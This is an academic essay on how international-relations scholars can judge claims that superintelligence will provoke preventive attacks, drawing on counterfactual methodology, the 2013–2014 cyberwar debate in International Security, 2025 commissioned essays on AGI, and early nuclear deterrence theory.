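### The preventive-attack claim, link by link

An author who can't find past cases of an event may still find past cases of its parts. The claim that superintelligence will provoke a preventive attack has at least four parts.

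| Link | Past cases | Observable implications now |
|---|---|---|
| A state comes close to superintelligence | None | Some, in the progress of existing systems |
| Its lead would give it a decisive advantage | None | None that could count against the claim |
| Rivals see this coming | Yes, with other weapons programmes | Yes, in what intelligence services watch |
| Rivals attack | Yes, against nuclear programmes | Some, in planning and sabotage |

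Anybody can follow the progress of AI systems, and an author can say what we should see if superintelligence is near, such as AI doing a growing share of AI research. But we would also see rapid progress now if AI development later stalled well short of superintelligence.

Governments have often had to judge whether a rival had a weapons programme, and their record is mixed. The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, surprised American officials because it came years earlier than their analysts expected. They followed China's nuclear programme for years before its first test in 1964, but in 2003 they believed in an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

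The link between a lead and a decisive advantage is the weakest. An author could look at whether a lead of a few months in AI already brings military or economic gains. But if it doesn't, a proponent can reply that the claim concerns a much larger lead, so the test could not disprove it. James Fearon disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about this link more than any other, and nothing either side could observe today would settle the disagreement.

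Governments act on what they believe, so an author can partly avoid this problem by claiming that rivals think the lead will be decisive, whether or not it would be. Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy thought that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted American resolve, and based his response on that belief. Evidence from Soviet archives later suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and was trying to deter an invasion. A claim about beliefs can be studied through speeches, budgets and, eventually, archives. But it is a different claim from the original, since rivals might then attack a state that was never going to reach superintelligence.

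Even good evidence for each link would not establish the whole claim, because the probability that all four hold is the product of each link's probability given the links before it. If each of these is 80 per cent, the probability of all four is 41 per cent, so a reviewer could accept every step and still think the prediction more likely wrong than right. If a paper claims only that an attack will follow once a state comes close to superintelligence, the arrival of the capability is assumed, and the probability of the remaining three links is 51 per cent.

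Lebow makes the point with a deliberately far-fetched story in which Mozart lives to 65, changes the course of European art and politics, and so prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the story has a probability of about 3 per cent with five steps and less than half of one per cent with eight. He thinks most interesting counterfactuals are no more probable than this one.

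Past cases are hard to apply here because we need the probability of an attack on a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and, if it is the United States or China, already has nuclear weapons. Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria were against weaker states without nuclear weapons. In *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber list the claim that weaker states are less likely to attack stronger ones among the most robust generalisations in IR. They call it close to trivial, but it suggests that past strikes would overstate the risk to a superpower. The fear of losing everything might make an attack more likely, but we have no past case from which to estimate by how much.

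The links may also undermine one another. Lebow considers the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba if he had won the 1960 election. It sounds plausible because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president would probably have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if Castro had fallen, there would have been no missiles in Cuba to bomb. Similarly, evidence that a rival has good intelligence supports one link in the preventive-attack claim but weakens another. If the rival's spies can learn that a laboratory is close to superintelligence, they can perhaps also steal enough to catch up, and then the lead is not decisive.

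A war over AI could still be likely even if this precise chain of events is improbable, because there may be many other routes to war. A government might mistake an accident at a data centre for sabotage, or a crisis over Taiwan's chip factories might escalate. Lebow asks authors to specify whether they are arguing for one particular world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world other than the actual one. Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence depends on the particular chain, but a general warning of war does not.

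### Does a theory have to wait for its tests?

Some senior scholars think the discipline already asks for too much testing. Mearsheimer and Walt (2013), in *Leaving Theory Behind*, complain of "simplistic hypothesis testing", in which a researcher picks a familiar outcome such as war, finds some variables that might explain it, and runs a regression, without saying much about why those variables should matter. They argue that statistics cannot make up for this lack of theory. Leaving an important variable out of a model, for example, is a mistake in the theory behind the model.

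They also say that theory is particularly valuable in situations with few precedents. Their main example is the atomic bomb, which created strategic problems that nobody had faced before and led scholars to invent deterrence theory. Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990), published in *International Security*, had similarly argued, largely from theory, that Europe would become more prone to war once the Cold War order was gone. Scholars still dispute how well the prediction has held up. The article is still a useful precedent for anyone who wants to publish on superintelligence, because it appeared in a leading journal even though it was about a situation that had not yet arisen.

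The argument is less permissive than it first appears. Mearsheimer and Walt call testing a core part of good social science and say a theory can be assessed by checking its logic, seeing whether cause and outcome vary together, and tracing whether the cause works as the theory says. For superintelligence, only the logic can be fully checked. They also expect a well-developed theory to define its terms, state where it applies and make unambiguous predictions. They contrast such theories with folk theories like the domino theory, the loose Cold War idea that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. A claim that leaves "attack" undefined is closer to the domino theory than to deterrence theory as scholars later developed it.

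Mearsheimer and Walt's view of assumptions is more useful to an author writing about an unprecedented technology. They argue that a theory's assumptions should at least roughly match political life, while some social scientists accept false assumptions as long as the theory's predictions come true. Nobody can yet check a prediction about superintelligence, but we can already check whether governments plan years ahead, or whether leaders distinguish a temporary disadvantage from a permanent one. If a theory's assumptions fail those checks, there is already reason to doubt it.

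Dan Reiter, replying on the Duck of Minerva blog, agreed that many tests have flaws but thought scholars should respond with better tests, not fewer. He also argued that testing helps to create theory. In 1976 Melvin Small and David Singer observed, without much theory, that democracies fight wars but not against each other, and the finding prompted decades of theoretical work. Reiter recommended fixing bad data by collecting better data, but there is none to collect on superintelligence. Without data, theorists of superintelligence also can't be surprised by a finding like Small and Singer's, so they may go on refining an idea that evidence would have overturned.

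Other defenders of testing worry that without it any story will be accepted. Lebow reports that during the Cold War, scholars who thought the Soviet Union was expansionist and scholars who thought it defensive each relied on counterfactuals that suited them. According to work he cites by Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller, neither side had stated its theory in a way that evidence could refute. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that ideology had also influenced which episodes counted as successes in the datasets scholars used to test deterrence. So demanding data doesn't guarantee objectivity either, though other scholars can at least inspect a dataset and dispute its coding.

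I think Reiter's general argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't give a reviewer a reason to ask for a regression that nobody can run.

 

### Scenarios in place of predictions

In *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Steven Weber gave a different answer. They argued that politics is too complicated and too dependent on accidents for general laws to yield reliable predictions, and that scholars should supplement the search for laws with scenarios. A scenario describes one way events could unfold. Scholars identify the main forces at work, separate what is fairly certain from what is not, and write several scenarios that resolve the uncertainties differently. Each scenario should include early signs that an observer could use to tell whether it is coming true.

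In *On the horizon*, their introduction to the anniversary issue of *Review of International Studies*, Coward, Paterson and colleagues (2024) say that the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War exposed the weakness of attempts to predict world politics from law-like regularities. They also warn against treating the future as a clean break with the past, as many people did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A writer on superintelligence should probably take both points seriously, since the subject invites confident prediction and talk of a new epoch.

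Scenarios have a precedent in a leading journal. In 1998 *Security Studies* published work by Stein, Barnett and twelve colleagues on how Israeli-Palestinian relations might look in 2002. They described their method as reasoning forward instead of backward. However, their subject had decades of history behind it, and they were looking only four years ahead.

Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, added their own coding to the TRIP database to find out what kinds of predictions IR articles make. A growing number of articles offer predictions, but most of these are generalisations, such as that one type of state is more likely to fight than another. Predictions about concrete situations remain a small share, and those with a detailed narrative or a stated period are rarer still. An article predicting how China would respond to an American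 lead in AI by 2030 would therefore be unusual both for its subject and for making a specific, dated prediction.

Scenarios have critics too. According to a 2016 post on the Oxford University Press blog, political scientists do not use them to predict what will happen, which makes it hard to say when one has failed. Patomäki's *Exploring Global Futures* (2010) reports the objection that scenarios may narrow people's sense of what is possible, because people stop considering futures outside an official-looking set. If most published scenarios about AI feature a race between the United States and China, readers may come to see that race as inevitable.

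In an experiment, Philip Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw more room for a different outcome when they thought about the violent endings. A vivid scenario of preventive war may have a similar effect on a reviewer without containing any new evidence.

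### Judging a story about something that has not happened

Scholars who study counterfactuals have thought hard about how to tell good stories from bad ones. The best-known criteria come from Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They ask an author to:

1. say clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow;
2. connect the two with principles that are consistent with each other and with the change;
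3. alter as few well-established historical facts as possible;
4. respect well-established theory;
5. respect well-established statistical findings;
6. draw out testable implications of the connecting principles and check them against other evidence.

Tetlock and Belkin wrote mainly about counterfactuals concerning the past, whose starting condition is false and will stay false. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, stresses that nobody can test a counterfactual directly. Superintelligence may still arrive, and if it does, people can check earlier claims about it against what happens. Hellmann (2019), in *How to Know the Future And How Not*, argues that knowledge of the future is not fundamentally different from knowledge of the past. That may be true of the reasoning, but there is usually much more evidence about the past. A historian who asks whether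 Britain and France could have deterred Hitler can read German documents, while a forecaster has no comparable records of the future.

The requirement of clarity is easy to apply even when there are no past cases. It includes saying how the supposed change comes about. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), Virmajoki's commentary on the six criteria, illustrates this by asking whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer is yes if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably no if nobody had gone shopping, because then there would have been no bread either. Similarly, rivals might react differently to a superintelligence that a company reached suddenly than to one that a government had announced years ahead, so an author has to say which is meant.

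Consistency is perhaps the most useful test for claims about the future, because it requires no data. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to invent cars would surely also have invented railways. A reviewer can ask a similar question about preventive attack. If an AI system is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, why can't it protect its data centres? An author can answer that rivals would strike earlier, while the system was still weak, but then has to explain how rivals would know so early that it would become powerful.

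The rule about altering few facts is much harder to apply. It is meant to exclude scenarios such as Napoleon having missiles, because the more we change people's circumstances, the less we can say about how they would behave. There are no established facts about 2035 to preserve, though an author could try to change as few present conditions as possible. But superintelligence would be a very large change, so the rule would count against every claim about it, including sound ones. It would also have counted against anyone in 1933 who predicted the atomic bomb. Virmajoki doesn't regard the rule as universal, but accepts that far-fetched changes are difficult to assess because we have no similar cases to compare them with. Levy's criteria, which favour small changes and short-term predictions, raise the same difficulty.

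Lebow doubts that IR has any generally accepted theories with which a counterfactual should be consistent. He would accept it if authors named the theories and findings they rely on, so that readers could judge them. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals, but Virmajoki would use this variety by mapping what each theory implies. Under one theory, whether a state launches a preventive attack might depend mainly on its fear of a rival's future power, and under another, on the profits both sides make from trade. Such a map would show a government which outcomes to prepare for, but not how likely each one is.

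Claims about the past and claims about the future differ most in their testable implications. An author making a claim about the future can publish dated predictions of what should happen at each link if the claim is right. Virmajoki raises two problems with such tests. A prediction may fail because a secondary assumption is wrong, not the theory, and people who have to prepare for the future cannot wait for the results. Dated predictions about the early links, such as how closely governments will be watching one another's laboratories in two years, would at least produce some results before anybody had to decide about an attack.

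## How security scholars received cyber weapons and artificial general intelligence

Security scholars faced a similar problem with cyber weapons before they faced it with AGI. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt started the academic debate about cyberwar in 1993, but *International Security* printed nothing on the subject until autumn 2013. Even then, scholars had few cases to study. Hackers had overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008, and Stuxnet had damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. As far as scholars knew, no cyberattack had killed anyone. The journal nevertheless printed two articles on cyber conflict in the same issue, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

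### Two articles in one issue

Lucas Kello, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, complained in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) that officials constantly warned about cyber threats while security scholars hardly analysed them. Cyberattacks are seldom openly violent, so they rarely fit the usual definition of war, but Kello thought they widened the range of harm that states and others could do without going to war. He worried that the weapons were potent and hard to defend against, and that they might destabilise relations between states.

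Kello expected readers to object that there was too little to study. He answered that technical complexity and problems of method "do not prohibit scholarly investigation", a line Jack Goldsmith (2013) quoted in a *Lawfare* post. The journal published Kello's article although it had no dataset. He largely defined terms, interpreted the handful of known attacks and proposed questions for later research. He also quoted statesmen, soldiers and spies on how serious the danger was.

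The other article was Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). Gartzke accused the alarmists of "arguing from opportunity to outcome". Almost anyone could injure a stranger in the street, and the United States could probably conquer Canada, but such attacks seldom or never happen, because the attacker would gain nothing. To show that cyberwar is likely, an author therefore has to explain what a government would gain from it.

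Governments mostly use force to coerce or to conquer, and Gartzke thought the internet was poorly suited to both. A state that wants to coerce another must convince it that an attack is coming and will hurt. Suppose a state has found a way to shut down its opponent's mobile phone networks. The opponent may dismiss the threat as a bluff without proof, but proof would show it which weakness to fix. Gartzke called such weapons "use and lose" capabilities and contrasted them with stealth aircraft, which remained useful for threats after the Americans revealed them because other countries were slow to find ways to counter them.

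Conquest requires a lasting change in the balance of power, but engineers can usually restore a power grid fairly quickly after a cyberattack. An attacker gains from the outage only by sending in conventional forces while it lasts. Gartzke concluded that cyberwar would appeal mainly to strong states fighting weaker ones, whereas many of the writers he criticised feared it would help the weak against the strong.

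Gartzke illustrated this with Pearl Harbor because the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, had been warning of a cyber version of it. Japan attacked in 1941 to weaken the American fleet long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify its gains. Gartzke asked readers to imagine that Japanese bombs could only have disabled ships for hours, days or weeks. Japan's leaders would have had to choose between invading the American mainland, which they knew they could not do, and provoking a war for almost no benefit. He admitted that such bombs were not very plausible, but the counterfactual works well because it changes only how long the damage lasts.

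The sceptical article was therefore no more empirical than the alarmed one. Gartzke reasoned from the general theory of war and from episodes that did not involve computers, including Germany's use of dive-bombers and Richard Nixon's bombing of Hanoi. The journal accepted both articles, which suggests that its reviewers valued a clear argument that engaged with existing theory more than evidence from many cyberattacks.

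Gartzke's reasoning also bears on the claim that states will attack a rival's AI project. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor partly because its leaders expected their position to decline, which is one of the motives the claim requires. His point about temporary damage may not apply to AI. In an ordinary war, a few weeks without electricity seldom changes who is stronger. But the whole purpose of sabotaging a training run is to delay it, and a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal if two states were months apart in a race to superintelligence.

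### The quarrel over Stuxnet

The journal printed a letter from Jon Lindsay, a University of California researcher who was working with Gartzke on a related project, together with Kello's reply, as *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Lindsay and Kello disagreed largely about how to interpret a few pieces of history.

Kello had written that British commanders in 1914 failed to see that the torpedo boat had made their surface fleet obsolete. Lindsay answered that the torpedo boat itself became obsolete, because the Royal Navy fitted its ships with searchlights, small guns for close range and thicker armour. German tanks defeated France in 1940, but those methods did not work the same way in Russia a year later. Lindsay argued more generally that organisation, doctrine and circumstances usually matter at least as much as the weapon.

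Lindsay also asked why there had been so few major attacks if the internet favoured attackers so strongly. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure, Stuxnet, which both he and Kello used as evidence. Kello thought it demonstrated what code could do. Lindsay pointed out that the attackers were among the best-equipped intelligence services in the world. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the expertise the agencies already had. Although the Iranians had left default passwords in place, the attackers still spent years on planning and reconnaissance. They also designed the worm to make enrichment less efficient instead of wrecking the plant, apparently because they were afraid of being caught.

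Nobody could tell from one case which reading was right. A researcher would have needed to study attacks by poorer states, or on better-defended plants, to find out whether money or weak defences made the difference. Lindsay had at least examined the case closely, in a *Security Studies* article published a few months before Kello's.

His complaint about Kello's witnesses was stronger. Officials' budgets and security companies' sales depend on cyber threats, so both have reasons to exaggerate them, and their warnings are weak evidence that the threats are real. The same caution applies to AI, where many of the best-known warnings and promises come from people who run AI companies. They may know things outsiders do not, but a reviewer can reasonably ask for support that does not depend on their word.

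Kello denied believing that technology determined strategy. He listed attacks of growing severity: the disruption in Estonia, the paralysis of Georgia's central bank and communications, the destruction of hundreds of Iranian centrifuges, and the Shamoon virus, which disabled tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. To those who asked where the catastrophic cyberattacks were, he replied, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" He suggested that there may have been nothing worse because states feared retaliation.

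The answer is clever, but the comparison is uneven because everybody knew after Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, whereas nobody had shown that a cyberattack could cause a comparable catastrophe. Severe attacks would be rare if governments feared retaliation, but also if the weapons were not much use. To separate the two explanations, a scholar would need to know why governments had decided against particular attacks, for example from the records of American officials who considered using cyber weapons in Iraq in 2003 or Libya in 2011.

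Kello conceded that cyber weapons had not yet killed anyone, and was willing to suppose they were bad at coercion. He thought the greater danger was that a government might mistake spying for the start of an attack, or that private hackers might draw states into a crisis. He noted that Estonian officials had considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause in 2007. He also accepted that he had left out important work on cyber conflict, but said very little of it connected cyber conflict with the discipline's basic concepts, such as anarchy and the balance of power. That defence is about theory and leaves Lindsay's objections to the evidence largely unanswered.

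### Counting the attacks

Brandon Valeriano was less polite than Lindsay. In a post on the Duck of Minerva blog, he called Kello's use of evidence "reckless" and the article an example of what future scholars should not do. He objected that Kello speculated from little information and wrongly accused the field of ignoring a subject many people were already working on. He preferred Gartzke's article, and he recommended his own, in which he and Ryan Maness had done the counting that others thought too difficult. He was hardly neutral, but his post probably resembles what a hostile reviewer would have written.

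Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, collected publicly known cyber operations between rival states, which are pairs of states with a long history of conflict, such as India and Pakistan. They included operations against companies and private citizens if a government was behind them. Ross (2017), in *State-on-state Cyberconflicts*, quotes their definitions of an incident as a single operation against a state and a dispute as a campaign between two states over a particular period. A dispute may contain one incident or several, often an opening move and the responses to it.

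They predicted that operations would be rare, do little damage, and mostly take place between states in the same region. They found 110 incidents, about ten a year, and 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had taken part. China was the most frequent attacker and Pakistan the most frequent target. Valeriano reported on the blog that the average severity was 1.65 out of 5. An earlier post on the same blog reported that most kinds of incident had no statistically significant effect on how rivals treated each other. The exception was denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. These made relations worse, although they are usually brief and mild.

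The totals changed a little as the work went on. A summary in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2012, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Fog of Reporting on Cyberwar* (2012), gave 95 attacks and 124 pairs of rivals, and the later book gave 111 incidents. The early summary used a severity scale on which five meant minimal damage and one meant death, so the scale must have been reversed by the time Valeriano cited 1.65 as evidence of restraint. These changes don't affect the conclusion, but they show that a number such as "average severity" depends on many choices.

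The more serious doubt concerns incidents that never became public. Valeriano and Maness searched for incidents in Google News, reports, books and testimony. In a roundtable on their book, published by Choucri, Burton and colleagues (2016), the political scientist Paul Diehl could hardly believe there had been only about a hundred incidents in a decade, given that one study counted 160 successful attacks a week on American companies alone. If the missing incidents were all trivial, he wrote, the finding about restraint would still hold. But defenders may have repelled serious attacks that never reached the newspapers, and Western media report more on attacks against the United States than on attacks between smaller countries.

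The finding about regions is also weaker than it looks. About three-quarters of the rivals that attacked each other were in the same region, but most rivals are neighbours anyway. Testing the prediction would require comparing that figure with the share of all 126 pairs that are in the same region.

The dataset made it much harder to claim that severe attacks were common, but even a complete list would not show why the attacks were so mild. Valeriano and Maness credited restraint, which they attributed to several causes, including fear of retaliation and of harming civilians. Diehl noted that most of the rivals were fighting over territory, which cyber weapons cannot capture, so the weapons may have been of little use to them, an explanation close to Gartzke's argument. The data also fit Kello's suggestion that fear of retaliation had prevented worse attacks.

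The record of 110 incidents could not rule out a future catastrophe either. If none of them killed anybody, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a death at about 2.7 per cent per incident. At ten incidents a year, that bound is consistent with a deadly attack roughly every four years.

Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, answered that every dataset on conflict is incomplete and that scholars must work with the data they have. Their example of the alternative to collecting data was a map from the security company Norse that appeared to show a worldwide cyberwar in real time. The American Defense Intelligence Agency shared the map, but it actually showed attacks, probably by automated programs, on decoy computers. Valeriano and Maness also reported a surprise that came from data collection and not from theory.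 Two other researchers had found that the intensity of a rivalry did not predict cyber conflict, while the possession of nuclear weapons was the best predictor.

In the same article they cited Kello for the view that collecting such data was impossible. But Kello's introduction had said that problems of method did not prevent research, and Valeriano's blog post had credited Kello with believing that data could be collected. The two disagreed less than the later article suggests. Kello thought concepts could come before systematic data, while Valeriano thought an author without data should say much less.

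### Which came first

Valeriano and Maness published their preliminary counts in November 2012, and Lindsay's study of Stuxnet appeared in July 2013. Kello's and Gartzke's articles came out in autumn 2013, the full dataset article in May 2014, and the letters between Lindsay and Kello in autumn 2014. This order gives writers on AGI no clear precedent for asking reviewers to accept a bold conceptual article first, with a debate and then a dataset to follow.

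Kello thus didn't prompt the first data collection, and Lindsay criticised him for overlooking it. The conceptual and empirical work happened at the same time. Kello's article may still have helped by giving other scholars an argument to criticise and by putting the subject in a journal that security scholars read. A writer on AGI can cite this as a precedent for publishing an argument early, but would still need to address existing evidence.

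Research on cyber conflict did become more empirical afterwards. *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2022) announced a second version of the dataset. The *Journal of Peace Research* later devoted a special issue of 11 articles to the field's move "from speculation to investigation", a phrase from the title given on Georgia Tech's *Cyber-Conflict* page. According to the same page, however, cyber conflict has been enormously difficult to investigate.

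### What later events settled

The wars in Ukraine and Syria gave researchers a much better test than Estonia or Stuxnet. Kostyuk and Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) compared the timing of cyberattacks with the timing of fighting. In Ukraine, hackers on both sides had trouble responding to battlefield events, let alone influencing them. In Syria, cyberattacks and fighting were independent of each other. Kostyuk and Zhukov concluded that cyberattacks were "not (yet) effective as tools of coercion in war", as Gartzke had predicted without such data.

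Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supported the same conclusion. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainians used to communicate. Russia combined the cyberattack with conventional force, much as Gartzke had said an attacker would have to, and Ukraine kept fighting. In *The Folly of Cyber War*, Roche and Blaine (2023) took the war as evidence that huge investments in cyber weapons had achieved little.

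Kello's claim about harm short of war has held up better than his critics expected. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. No government treated it as an act of war, although some insurers invoked war exclusions to avoid paying. The attack was also far less restrained than one would have expected from the pattern of 2001–2011.

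The 2016 American election exposed a different weakness in the data. Steven Ross, a security consultant, argued that disrupting a presidential election would be a severe effect even if nobody was hurt. In a reply printed with Ross's article, Valeriano played down the theft of Democratic Party emails and said the world was seeing espionage, not war. He may have been right to call it espionage, but the theft and publication of emails will score as minor on a severity scale that mainly measures damage and death, whatever the political consequences.

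Lindsay had already suggested in 2014 that cyber tools would be most useful for espionage, piracy and protest because they were bad at coercion and conquest. This is fairly close to Kello's emphasis on harm between war and peace, and events since then fit both descriptions. The main claim they refute is that a cyber Pearl Harbor was likely, which Panetta and other officials asserted more confidently than Kello did.

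### Reasoning about AGI in 2025

In 2025 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND commissioned essays on the race to AGI, several of them by established IR scholars. The editors of the volume (Kreps and colleagues) did not ask for a common definition of AGI and printed the essays after light editing. RAND has its own quality checks, but the contributors did not have to compete for journal space or satisfy an anonymous reviewer who wanted a case study. The essays therefore show how scholars reason about AGI when nobody requires historical evidence.

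Most of these scholars started from an existing theory and asked whether AGI would undermine it. According to the editors' introduction, James Fearon considered whether AGI would let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike. He thought not, because the attacker could never rehearse such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or rely on other ways of delivering a warhead. A reviewer can check much of this, since these defences exist or are easy to specify. A reviewer would find it harder to judge whether the operation would be as complicated for a system much more capable than today's planners, though even that system could not test its plan on a real enemy in advance.

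Fearon was more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine a society through mass manipulation. Kello had similarly argued that the cyber revolution might do more to change which actors matter than to change the balance of power between states.

Karl Mueller argued that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. He adapted deterrence theory to preventing attacks on AI projects. A government can threaten to retaliate, offer rivals a share of the benefits, or protect its facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage or cyberattack because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller's idea is among the easiest in the volume to support with history, because scholars have long studied how leaders misjudge one another's weapons.

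Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagreed about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thought the most dangerous time would be a long period in which governments were unsure how close their rivals were, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thought speed was itself the danger because it encouraged companies and governments to neglect safety and security, which he said was already visible in the industry. Kreps's argument depends on a faster race also being more open, and researchers could begin to test that now by checking whether AI companies publish more or less about their systems as competition intensifies.

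Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe had the most systematic evidence. They argued that arms control would be very difficult for AI because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and closely intertwined, so inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They suggested that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Their argument about arms control comes from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article in *International Organization* in which they rated modern weapons technologies on the same two properties and compared the ratings with the record of arms control. The proposed cartel has no such record to support it.

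### Lessons from human wars

Two other essays for Perry World House were more sceptical about AGI itself. Jon Lindsay, by now a veteran of the cyber debate, called the stories people tell about AGI contradictory and put the chance of its arriving soon close to zero. Showing that a story contradicts itself requires no data, but a forecast has to rest on evidence about the technology. AI systems have improved quickly since 2025, and anyone who repeated Lindsay's estimate in October 2026 would have to explain what would stop that progress.

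Brundage forecast the opposite, that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. Readers will soon be able to judge this forecast, provided they can agree on what "capable" means. Earlier arguments about cyberwar seldom included a date, which is one reason both sides could keep claiming that the same events supported them.

Alex Weisiger drew on past wars to argue that people easily overstate the advantage of moving first. Many past cases support him. Japan's surprise attack in 1941 gave it a temporary advantage in a war it lost, and by late 1944 the Germans, who had overrun France with tanks, were relying on fixed defences themselves. Whether this also holds for AGI depends on why early advantages faded.

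Some of the reasons were human. Pearl Harbor enraged the American public and made the negotiated peace Japan was counting on much less likely. Armies also took time to learn to use a new weapon, which gave their enemies time to respond. A state with AGI might plan and reorganise much faster than a general staff can, so its enemies might not have years to catch up. If both sides had comparable systems, though, the defender would adapt faster too.

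Other reasons had little to do with human nature. Factories take time to build, an untested weapon may fail, and a defender with a large industrial base can replace its losses. Countermeasures such as searchlights against torpedo boats worked because the weapon had a physical weakness, and drones or missiles designed by an AGI would have physical weaknesses too. Weisiger's lesson is therefore fairly safe to apply to an AGI that improves ordinary armed forces, but much less so to one that could win before its opponents had built anything in response, and historical evidence can't establish which kind AGI would be.

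### Articles that passed review

Some authors have got arguments about advanced technology through peer review by choosing their claims carefully. Nathan Sears's *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, is about threats to the survival of humanity, and human extinction can have no past case. Sears mainly theorized about how such dangers affect international politics, which did not require him to show how likely any one of them was.

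Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay took the opposite approach in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in *International Security*. They wrote about existing kinds of machine learning, which they treated as a less expensive way of making predictions. Drawing on economics and on how organisations make decisions, they argued that lowering the cost of prediction makes good data and human judgement more valuable in war. Readers can check this argument as armies adopt these systems, but it would be of little use for understanding a machine whose judgement was better than a general's.

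Vaynman and Volpe's article in *International Organization* is perhaps the most useful model for someone writing about AGI. They made a general claim about weapons technologies, for which there are many cases, and that claim can then be applied to AI. Critics can dispute whether AI belongs with the other technologies, but they cannot say the theory lacks evidence.

### What the receptions say about reviewers

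Kello's and Gartzke's articles show that a leading security journal can publish a claim about a new technology without a dataset or a long list of cases, but they do not show how often this happens. *International Security* has an unusually strong focus on technology and policy, and two articles, perhaps chosen partly because they disagreed, may be better evidence about its editors than about reviewers elsewhere. The cyberwar debate took 20 years to reach the journal, perhaps because reviewers resisted the subject, or perhaps only because few scholars submitted anything on it.

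The journal accepted an article that Valeriano, another specialist in the same small field, considered a disaster, which suggests how much can depend on who reviews it. Luck in reviewers matters especially for an author with few cases, because reviewers who agree about the facts can still disagree about how far an argument may go beyond them.

AGI is also a harder case than cyber weapons were. In 2013 scholars could at least argue about what Stuxnet had done. Those who wrote about AGI in 2025 had no comparable event. Their essays were commissioned, so publication is almost no evidence of how anonymous reviewers would have judged them. The essays by Mueller and by Vaynman and Volpe would probably have fared best with such reviewers, because misperception and arms control both have long histories that do not depend on AGI.

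## Formal models and theory built before the cases

The scholars who reasoned about AGI from theory in 2025 were following the first nuclear strategists, who published their theory of deterrence before the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear deterrence is the discipline's best-known theory of an event that has never happened, a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Later theorists have turned more to formal models, whose logic a reviewer can check before any case exists.

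### Deterrence theory before the crises

Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He argued that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have to exist mainly to avert them. He reasoned that ten bombs at most would destroy any city, no defence would stop every bomber or rocket, and other countries would have bombs within five to ten years. An attacker would therefore have to expect to lose its own cities, provided the victim had protected its means of striking back.

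Brodie had evidence for some of these premises. On one day in August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of 101 approaching German flying bombs. The result was superb, but Brodie remarked that Londoners would not have thought so if the other four had been atomic. The Soviet test of 1949 soon confirmed his premise about other countries. Only his conclusion, that fear of retaliation would keep two nuclear powers from fighting, had no historical case to support it.

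The economist Thomas Schelling used simple games but little mathematics in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Stephen Walt noted in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) that Schelling warned social scientists against treating strategy as "solely a branch of mathematics". Much of Schelling's evidence came from everyday life. He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. He inferred that people can often settle on an obvious solution, which he called a focal point, even when the mathematics of the game favours no solution over another.

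Schelling also begins his argument about surprise attack with a household example, in which a homeowner with a gun comes upon an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and knowing that the other is afraid makes each more afraid. Schelling thought two states with vulnerable missiles could stumble into war in the same way.

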